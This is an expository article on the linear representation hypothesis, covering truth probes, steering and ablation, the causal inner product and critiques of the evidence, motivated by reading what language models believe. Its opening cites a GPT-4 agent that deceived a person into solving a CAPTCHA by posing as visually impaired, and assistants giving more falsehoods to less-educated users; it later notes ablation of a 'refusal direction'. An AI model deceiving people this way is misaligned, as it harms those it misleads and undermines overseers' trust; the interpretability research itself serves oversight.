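# The linear representation hypothesis and reading what language models believe

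## Activations, directions and the argument from directions to beliefs

The linear representation hypothesis says that neural networks, including language models, represent concepts as fixed directions in the space of their internal activations. The sentiment of a review or the gender of a noun, for example, would each have its own direction, and the distance of an activation along that direction would reflect how strongly the concept is present in the text. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, and the weak form covers only some.

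Truth might be one of these concepts. If the activations for true statements lay on one side of the space and those for false statements on the other, someone with access to the activations could check which side a statement falls on instead of relying on the model's answer. This would be useful because a model's answer may differ from what it represents internally. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives two examples from models of that time. In the first, assistants produced more falsehoods when the prompt described a less-educated user. In the second, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps automated programs out of websites, by posing as someone with impaired vision. The agent had written in its notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, so the deception was easy to spot. When a model writes nothing like this, an observer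 needs other evidence, and the activations might provide it. Marks and Tegmark would like a technique that determines whether a given model believes a given statement.

### From text to points in a space

Before a language model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into the list of the current one. The other part, a small network known as an MLP, works on each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the old one:

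list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

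An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map and three specify a point in a room, an activation specifies a point in a space with one dimension per number. Small models have hundreds of these dimensions, and large ones have up to tens of thousands. Averages, distances and angles are calculated with the same formulas as in two dimensions.

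The individual entries in the list mean little by themselves. If you rotated the whole space and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, every entry would change but the model would behave exactly as before. So researchers look for directions, which combine many entries, rather than a "truth entry" at a fixed place in the list.

Researchers also have to choose which token to read. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a true statement and a false one, then copied activations from one run into the other, one position and one layer at a time. The copy shifted the model's output towards TRUE at some positions, including the last word of the statement and the punctuation mark after it. Information about the whole statement seems to collect there, so they read the activations at the punctuation mark, using layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B, a mid-sized open model from Meta.

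### Finding a direction

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, and eight statements about cities produced the invented values below. The eight activations average to (0, 0).

| City | True statement | Activation | False statement | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lausanne | is in Switzerland | (1, −2) | is in Portugal | (−5, −2) |
| Porto | is in Portugal | (2, −1) | is in Spain | (−4, −1) |
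| Madrid | is in Spain | (4, 1) | is in France | (−2, 1) |
| Paris | is in France | (5, 2) | is in Switzerland | (−1, 2) |

In this table, going from the false statement about a city to the true one always moves the activation by (6, 0). Going from an obscure city to a famous one moves it along (1, 1).

The simplest way to find a truth direction is the difference of means. The true statements average (3, 0) and the false ones (−3, 0), so subtracting gives (6, 0), a horizontal arrow. A statement's score is the projection of its activation onto this direction. To compute it, we shorten the arrow to length one, giving u = (1, 0), multiply the matching entries of the activation and u, and add the products. The true statements score 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the false ones −5, −4, −2 and −1. A threshold at zero, halfway between the two averages, sorts all eight correctly. A new statement, "Ghent is in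 Belgium", with activation (3, 0), scores 3 and counts as true.

Logistic regression gets to a direction by another route. It looks for weights w and an offset b that bring

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

close to 1 for the activations a of true statements and close to 0 for false ones. When a straight line can separate the two groups completely, as here, unrestricted fitting moves towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. Along the horizontal, the nearest true and false statements are 2 apart. Along (1, −1), also shortened to length one, every true statement scores 2.1 and every false one −2.1, which makes a gap of 4.2. So logistic regression settles on (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the difference of means. The usual definition does not settle the matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the truth direction as the perpendicular to a plane that separates true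 from false, and many planes can do that.

The better direction depends on its use. If London is famous enough, the activation for "London is in Poland" might be (1, 4). The difference of means gives this a score of 1 and wrongly classifies the statement as true. Logistic regression gives −2.1 and correctly classifies it as false, because its direction, (1, −1), cancels out fame. But activations in this toy model don't move along (1, −1) when a statement goes from false to true. Marks and Tegmark make the same point with another two-dimensional sketch. They prefer the difference of means for identifying the direction itself. To classify more data of the same kind, they correct it by multiplying by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which in a case like the toy one would turn the direction towards (1, −1). In their experiments on LLaMA-2 models, difference-of-means probes generalised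 about as well as other probes, and the directions they found had more influence on the models' outputs.

Both methods produce a linear probe, a predictor that works from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. On real activations, the two methods can find nearly the same direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, using positive and negative adjectives in template film reviews. The difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions had a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% means identical; a random direction had a similarity of 0.5% with either. The small difference still had some effect on how well each direction matched GPT-4's labels for the tokens with the most extreme scores. The labels matched the difference-of-means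 direction on 80% of the tokens and the logistic-regression direction on 89%.

### Steering and ablation

A probe only reads. To find out what a direction does, researchers change activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

a′ = a + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. With v = (6, 0) and α = 1, "London is in Poland" moves from (1, 4) to (7, 4), where "London is in England" would lie in the toy model. The logistic-regression direction classifies better but works less well as a steering vector here. A push of the same length along it moves the statement to about (5.2, −0.2), where it is classified as true but has also lost the information that London is famous.

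*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) applies this formula at each generation step of a reasoning model. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations for responses to a prompt that induces a trait and those for responses to a prompt that inhibits it. In one example, adding the vector for an "arbiter" persona partway through made the model stop reasoning once it had committed to a solution.

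Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction (u again has length one):

a′ = a − (a·u)u

With u = (1, 0), ablation changes the activations for both statements about Paris to (0, 2), so they no longer distinguish the true statement from the false one. Tigges and colleagues used both interventions on sentiment. Adding increasingly negative multiples of their sentiment direction made the continuations of a glowing film review increasingly negative. Ablating the direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying real review phrases as positive or negative.

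The additions in the residual stream do not guarantee results like these. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that after someone adds v at one layer, every later layer applies non-linear operations to a changed input. Each layer's own contribution therefore changes too, and the final activation is not simply the old one plus v. Steering often works anyway, but this is an empirical finding about particular directions in particular models and does not follow from the architecture.

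### From word analogies to the hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported a result about word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gave a result close to the embedding of "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" seemed to have roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen". Such analogies became a standard test of embeddings. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", a program computes c − a + b and picks the word, other than a, b and c, whose embedding points in the closest direction.

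GloVe, a set of embeddings from 2014, scored 75% on such questions, but the score depended heavily on the choice of questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that country–capital pairs made up more than half of the semantic questions in the common benchmark. They built a larger test of 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. Their own GloVe embeddings scored 80.4% on the old test, higher than the originals, but 28.5% on the new one. The embeddings did fairly well on regular changes of word form, such as plurals, but poorly on synonyms, part–whole relations, and most prefixes and suffixes. A second kind of embedding, built from word counts, scored between 69% and 79% on capitals, depending on the settings, and zero on matching animals to their shelters (fox to den).

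Gladkova and colleagues could not tell whether the embeddings lacked the missing relations or encoded them in a form that subtraction does not recover. Either way, finding a striking direction for one concept is poor evidence that another concept will have one.

The modern wording comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ, and a text in which the features take the values x₁, x₂ and so on produces the activation

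x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The city table has this form, with truth along (1, 0) and fame along (1, 1). Only this last stage has to be linear, and the model can use any amount of non-linear computation to compute from the words whether a statement is true.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They found that in a substantial share of this work, researchers assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors.

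### Five steps from a direction to a belief

A probe that sorts new statements correctly does not by itself show what a model believes. That conclusion depends on five claims, and the probe's accuracy directly supports only the first.

1. Concepts are directions. For truth to be readable by projection, activations have to differ between true and false statements along some fixed line.

2. The direction carries more than the wording of the text. In the city table each country appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so no country name reveals the answer. Without that balance a probe could succeed by picking up names, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that probes can indeed score well by memorising word identities. This is why Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, wants every probe score set against a floor, the score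 that a predictor reaches from simple features of the input without seeing the activations.

3. The model uses the direction. A researcher trains the probe from outside, and it may pick up information that plays no part in producing the output. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use, and complain that the literature often runs the two together. Steering and ablation address use.

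4. The direction works for truth across subjects and sentence forms. A probe trained on cities may have found something narrower, for instance that "Paris" and "France" often occur together. It would then score "Paris is not in France" as true. Marks and Tegmark raise this possibility themselves, and earlier truth probes had already failed on statements containing the word "not".

5. The direction tracks the model's own view. The labels "true" and "false" come from researchers, and Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that their models very likely understood. On such statements the facts, the model's view and what most people would say all agree, so a good score cannot tell them apart. They separate when a model has learned something false, or when it continues a text whose narrator is mistaken. Those are the cases in which someone would most want to know what the model believes,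 and "belief" brings further requirements of its own.

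## What it means to say a concept is represented linearly

Researchers who say that concepts are directions may mean any of three things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found all three in earlier work and gave each a name:

- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the activation.
- Subspace: changing the concept and nothing else shifts the activation by the same vector, whatever the context. A looser version lets the length of the shift vary but not its direction.
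- Intervention: adding that vector to an activation changes the output as a change in the concept would.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, similarly distinguishes features that a network embeds linearly from features that a linear method can decode.

### A good probe without a shared direction

A probe can classify every statement correctly even when the subspace claim is false. The table has four pairs of statements, two about cities and two about chemical elements, and gives each statement an invented activation of two numbers.

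| Subject | False statement | Activation | True statement | Activation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | is in Spain | (−2, 1) | is in France | (2, 5) | (4, 4) |
| Madrid | is in France | (−3, 2) | is in Spain | (1, 6) | (4, 4) |
| Gold | is a gas | (−2, −1) | is a metal | (2, −5) | (4, −4) |
| Helium | is a metal | (−3, −2) | is a gas | (1, −6) | (4, −4) |

The first number is positive for every true statement and negative for every false one, so a vertical line at zero separates all eight statements by truth. But the shift from false to true is up and to the right for city statements, and down and to the right for element statements. These two shifts are perpendicular (4 × 4 + 4 × −4 = 0).

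The difference of means is (4, 0), which is 45 degrees away from all four shifts. Adding it to "Gold is a gas" gives (2, −1), which the probe classifies as true, although "Gold is a metal" lies at (2, −5). Adding the city shift instead gives (2, 3), which the probe also classifies as true and which is much closer to "Paris is in France" than to any statement about gold. The text a model would write from either point depends on its later layers, which the probe's accuracy does not measure.

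In real networks, a direction that represents a concept in one setting may not represent it in another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, studied 46 image models and concepts that appear in visually unrelated settings. For example, the step from two to three can appear in dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits or spheres. No two photographs differ in just one concept, so they paired each activation for "two" with a nearby one for "three" from the same setting and checked whether the shifts pointed the same way. Within a setting, the two-to-three shifts lined up better than chance in every case, but a direction taken from one setting lined up with the shifts in another in only 46.9% of cases. For the step from dry to wet, the figures were 97.8% within a setting and 18.3% across settings.

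Models with more consistent directions within each setting also tended to share them across settings. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that text has an advantage over images because the word "three" appears in both "three fingers" and "the digit three". Language models may therefore do better, but this needs to be checked for each concept.

### The strong and weak forms

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished the strong form of the hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are directions, from the weak form, that some or many are.

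Counterexamples can refute the strong form, and researchers have offered several, such as models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak form is much harder to refute because it claims only that some features are directions. A single convincing direction confirms it. If a concept lacks one, a defender can reply that the claim never covered that concept, as Lee and colleagues complain.

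Smith considers the weak form well supported, but explained in a later comment that this was roughly the modest claim that one can often find uncontroversial examples. Lee and colleagues add that evidence may not even carry over between features with the same name. For example, one study of "gender" looks at the change from "king" to "queen", and another looks at gender bias in sentences about a nurse. New models also keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested.

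Smith doubts the strong form and warns against treating the successes as typical. A network might follow a rule without storing it as a feature. For instance, it could pick legal knight moves in chess through a collection of circuits and heuristics, with no direction that represents how knights move. Some directions might also represent things that make sense only inside the computation, such as a counter in a loop. So even if the strong form were true, truth might not be one of the features a model uses.

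### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

Park and colleagues set out to prove how measurement, subspace and intervention relate. They work with the model's final step. By then the model has turned a text x into a final activation λ(x). Each word y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector of its own, the unembedding vector γ(y), and the probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

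"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" treats a concept as anything that can change in isolation, and specifies it through counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept. "King" and "queen" are such a pair for gender, and so are "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't change into both languages at once.

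Suppose the subspace claim holds for gender, so that γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all the other differences are positive multiples of one vector γ̄. Measurement then follows in one line:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·γ̄

Here α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The vector γ̄ therefore works as a linear probe without any training. It measures which of two words the model is more likely to produce next, a narrower purpose than most probes have. Lee and colleagues also note that an ordinary probe learns its direction from labelled examples and may not learn γ̄. For example, if most French texts were about men, a probe trained to detect French might also partly detect gender.

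To intervene on a concept, one needs a vector to add to the activation. Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," where switching from the first to the second changes the odds for one concept but not for any separable concept. They prove that if the activations for all such pairs differ by positive multiples of one vector λ̄, then λ̄ has a positive dot product with the γ̄ of its own concept and a dot product of zero with the γ̄ of every separable concept. Adding λ̄ for gender to an activation therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

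So each concept has one vector for reading (γ̄) and another for writing (λ̄). Converting one to the other requires a notion of angle, which training does not determine. If we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every final activation, the dot products between them stay the same, and so do the model's probabilities. But the unembedding directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not.

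Park and colleagues' answer is to let meaning decide. They define a causal inner product as one that makes the reading vectors of causally separable concepts orthogonal, and they propose

⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩ = γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the whole vocabulary. If this is a causal inner product, and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, then λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄. A list of word pairs then yields both a probe and a steering vector.

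These results assume that the word differences are parallel, which is an empirical question. The formula also assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on a separable one. Even under these assumptions, a whole family of inner products fits. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them, and they use the simplest.

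They tested the framework on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts, 22 of them from Gladkova and colleagues' analogy test. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair lined up with it. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, which older word embeddings had also handled poorly.

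The vectors also worked for reading and writing. The French-to-Spanish direction separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the male-to-female direction did not. The model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding enough of the writing vector for gender to the model's representation made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

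### Two objections to the proof

The formula for P(y | x) contains only the final activation, so the theorems cover only the last layer. Most work on truth, including Marks and Tegmark's, reads earlier layers, and Lee and colleagues object to citing the proof to support claims about those layers. Park and colleagues themselves state that they do not address intermediate layers.

Lee and colleagues partly connect probing to intervention by noting that, at any layer, adding αv to an activation raises its dot product with v by α‖v‖². This arithmetic describes only the change in the probe's score. Intervention concerns whether the later layers respond to the change, which the arithmetic doesn't show.

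Truth poses a further problem because the method requires concepts that a pair of single-token outputs can express. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, find it unclear how to define truthfulness this way. They also doubt that a word pair picks out a single concept. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards.

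They object mainly to treating orthogonality as evidence. The objection goes back to an earlier post by Golechha and Nandi, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and its main target is a follow-up paper by Park's group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025). The follow-up extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. In Google's small Gemma-2B model, the group found the predicted right angles between levels of a hierarchy, for example between the vector for "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal".

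Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects, and got very similar right angles. The right angles also appeared when they replaced the unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. Joy and sadness were also orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

The formula itself explains part of this. Using the inverse covariance amounts to whitening the vocabulary, which pushes the word vectors towards being perpendicular to one another. For example, suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, and whitening gives six perpendicular vectors of length one. We can make up two categories, calling a, b and c "bleggs" and the others "rubes". Even though these categories are arbitrary, the step from rube to blegg, a + b + c − d − e − f, is orthogonal to the step from b to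 a, which is a − b, because the dot product is 1 − 1 = 0.

Real vocabularies have many more words than the space has dimensions, so whitening can't make all the word vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine between two of them averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

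So near-orthogonality tells us very little about whether a model keeps meaningful concepts apart.

The objection doesn't affect the theorems or the finding that word pairs for the same concept line up. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular, so chance can't explain why the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the one from "man" to "woman".

### Saying exactly what the claim is

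Two papers from 2026 try to repair the hypothesis by making people state it more fully. Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer until someone names a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. Their definition then has two parts. The first concerns formation. A model represents a feature linearly at a location if some weights W and offset b satisfy

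average over the dataset of ℓ(W a(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where a(x) is the activation for text x, y(x) is the feature's correct value, ℓ measures the error and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. The other part concerns use. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on it produces the matching change in the output.

An experiment could refute the claim that a linear probe at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B separates true from false statements about cities with at most 5% errors. "Truth is a direction in language models" is too vague to test this way because it doesn't specify a model, layer, dataset or error rate. The choice of feature matters as much as these details. In Othello-GPT, a model trained on records of a board game, linear probes were poor at distinguishing black pieces from white but almost perfect at distinguishing "mine" from "yours" (the current player's pieces from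 the opponent's).

The drawback is that each result has a very narrow scope. The definition also leaves out the subspace claim. The invented activations for cities and elements pass the formation test with no errors, although the two subjects share no direction of change. A probe that merely detected telltale words would also pass, if the dataset allowed it.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim of linear representation should also specify which changes to the activations count as mere redescription. They describe these changes using a group, which here means a collection of changes that can be combined and undone, and they compare three such groups. The more changes a group allows, the fewer properties stay the same under all of them, which leaves fewer properties to make claims about.

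| Changes that count as redescription | What they preserve | A claim that survives them |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a translation | Parallel lines, subspaces | All pairs for a concept differ by parallel vectors |
| Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, translation | Angles as well | Two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99 |
| Rotation, reflection, translation | Lengths as well | A steering vector of a certain length is enough |

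The choice matters because probes and steering vectors change differently when the activation space is stretched. Suppose a probe's weights and a steering vector are both (1, 1), and we double the first number of every activation. The steering vector becomes (2, 1), but the probe has to become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same scores. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine similarity, as researchers often do, therefore assumes that stretching the space changes something meaningful.

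The architecture sometimes determines whether the angle between two vectors is meaningful. Attention compares tokens through dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Stretching all the keys along one direction, and shrinking the queries along it by the same factor, changes the angles between keys but not the model's output. Those angles are therefore not a property of the model's behaviour. This change leaves the residual stream untouched, so it gives no reason to reject angles measured there.

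Assumptions can also change halfway through a study. Yao and colleagues give the example of well-known work by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse requests. That work uses the same difference-of-means vector for steering, where its length matters, and for ablation, where only its direction matters. Both interventions work, but Arditi and colleagues treat them as evidence about one object when they conclude that there is "a single refusal direction".

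Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights and that its angles are facts about that model. They ask only that anyone making a more general claim first show that the angles stay stable across training runs.

### Why the maps have to be linear

All these definitions restrict researchers to linear maps, even though neural networks compute non-linear functions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when researchers use more powerful, non-linear probes.

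Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher picks a variable in the algorithm and looks for it in the activations using an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites each activation in new coordinates. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from another input, maps everything back and lets the network finish. The swap succeeds if the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The map is usually linear, a rotation or reflection of the space.

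Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm for its task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in order.
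- The network solves the task.

The assumption about different inputs is important because, if every text has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the text and rearrange the numbers to suit the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Probes raise the same worry, because a flexible enough classifier could compute the answer itself from the information about the text that the activation preserves. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so the model has to do much more of the computation.

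In practice the problem is even worse than the theorem suggests, because it also affects networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the first- or the second-named friend is giving. With non-linear maps, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in untrained Pythia language models with random weights. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave almost perfect results throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task.

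Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this supports the linear representation hypothesis, but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. The reasoning also risks being circular, because a method that assumes linear representations can't easily test for them. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

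A probe restricted to linear maps may miss information that the model represents in another form. Lee and colleagues cite 2021 work by White and colleagues in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

Researchers can check a learned map, linear or not, by testing it on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, the success rate was low. A map that had found the variable should have worked for any pair of names.

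## Why training might produce linear directions, and how many fit

Language models are trained to predict the next token. The training objective does not specify how models should represent concepts, so if they represent them as linear directions, something about the prediction task, the text or the architecture must favour this.

### Softmax and gradient descent

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simplified account of language in which every token stands for a unique combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female. A context determines some of these concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". The model has a vector f for each context and a vector g for each token, and a token's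 probability is proportional to exp(f·g), as in Park and colleagues' analysis.

Suppose gender is independent of the other concepts. In a context that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" against "king" then equal the odds of "woman" against "man". A model that has learned these odds satisfies

f·(g(queen) − g(king)) = f·(g(woman) − g(man))

for every such context. Within the space that these contexts span, the two steps must therefore be the same. But Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict to require matching odds in every context, and in their simulations the steps came out nearly parallel even when the concepts depended on one another. They found a second cause in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers little by little to reduce its prediction error.

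This cause involves contexts that do settle gender. In the simplified picture, "king" has a probability of zero after a context that requires a woman. Softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero. It only gets closer as the dot products grow, so training keeps pushing the vectors apart. Let v be the step from "king" to "queen", and let the contexts for a woman and a man have the invented vectors (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Each update adds a small multiple of

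e^(−v·(2, 1)) × (2, 1) + e^(v·(−2, 1)) × (2, −1)

Both terms increase the first entry of v. If the second entry is positive, the second term is larger and decreases that entry. If it is negative, the first term is larger and increases it. So v grows along (1, 0) while its other component shrinks towards zero, wherever v started. The same two contexts affect the step from "man" to "woman", so it ends up pointing the same way.

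Jiang and colleagues prove this for any number of word pairs when the context vectors stay fixed. If training also changes the context vectors, and they start from suitable values, the step between the two contexts lines up with the word steps. That would align Park and colleagues' reading and writing vectors and help explain why ordinary angles are often meaningful although the training objective doesn't determine them. The proofs cover only a simplified loss with two contexts per concept, a small part of what a language model learns.

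In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 between steps for the same concept. The pattern also held when they left out some contexts or used another training algorithm.

Jiang and colleagues then tested LLaMA-2-7B. Steps between words for the same concept were partly aligned, and steps for different concepts were nearly orthogonal. The near-orthogonality is weak evidence, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. In a more informative test, they took passages from books in French and Spanish translation, averaged the differences between their activations, and compared the result with the word steps for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish word step was the closest match, but the similarities were at most about 0.35, far lower than in the simulations.

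This result fits the theory but doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause. Park and colleagues' theorem already implies some match between a concept's reading and writing vectors. The gradient descent explanation also predicts that the two vectors will become nearly parallel, but in LLaMA-2 they were not.

### Frequent facts and rare ones

The theory also doesn't explain why some concepts have a linear form in real models and others lack one. Lee and colleagues single out work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) for studying when linear structure appears. Merullo and colleagues looked at factual relations, such as the one between a country and its currency, and approximated each with one matrix W and one offset b:

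final activation for the object ≈ W × (earlier activation for the subject) + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples, then used them to edit facts, for instance to make a model predict that Miles Davis played the guitar rather than the trumpet. A relation's score was the share of edits that worked. Fitting W and b tests for a looser kind of linearity than a direction, because a matrix can move each country differently. A high score therefore does not mean that one vector leads from every country to its currency.

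The scores depended strongly on how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data. For two OLMo models, whose training data is public, the correlation with the logarithm of this count was 0.82. The average score passed 0.9 once a relation's pairs had appeared together often enough:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
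| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

Relations above the threshold scored well even early in training. At the other extreme, stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given five worked examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. A model can therefore answer correctly without representing the relation in this linear form, so the failure of a linear method is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

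Lee and colleagues leave open whether frequency causes the linear form and whether other factors matter. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a theoretical reason to expect frequency to have some effect of this kind. If a model has too few dimensions to keep everything, minimising the prediction error preserves the directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, which directions are kept depends on the product of these two factors. In general, though, the theory identifies a subspace rather than individual named features, so it doesn't guarantee a direction for any particular concept.

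### How a truth direction could form from co-occurrence

Truth is useful in this sense only if knowing whether one statement is true helps predict the text that follows. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it does, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat.

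They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only indirect support, since an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

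Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which true statements do cluster together. Each four-token text contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the texts and random in the rest.

A model that has memorised the facts but can't tell the two kinds of text apart should give the correct final attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that can tell them apart can be confident in true texts and spread its guesses in false ones. With many possible attributes, this saves

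−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per prediction. The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A one-layer transformer can detect the difference by cancellation. Its attention part averages a contribution from the subject and one from the attribute. "France" contributes a component for Paris and a negative component for France. "Paris" contributes the reverse, so the two contributions cancel in "France Paris". In "France Rome", four components remain, for Paris, France, Italy and Rome. If every component has size 1 before averaging, each of these has size ½ afterward.

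The activation also contains the current token and a marker for its position, each of size 1. Its length is therefore √2 ≈ 1.41 after a true statement and √(2 + 4 × ¼) ≈ 1.73 after a false one. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, rescales all activations to the same length. If that length is 1, the position marker becomes 1/1.41 = 0.71 after a true statement and 1/1.73 = 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe can separate these values with a threshold between them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model no linear probe could separate true from false before the rescaling. The rescaling also increases the score for the memorised answer after a true statement, which makes the model more confident about the next statement.

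When they trained all the parameters, with ρ at 0.99, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training examples, but a probe could read truth from the activations only after about 7,500 batches. With more true texts, the encoding took longer to appear, and when every text was true it never appeared. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. Each learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show that one direction would work for several subjects.

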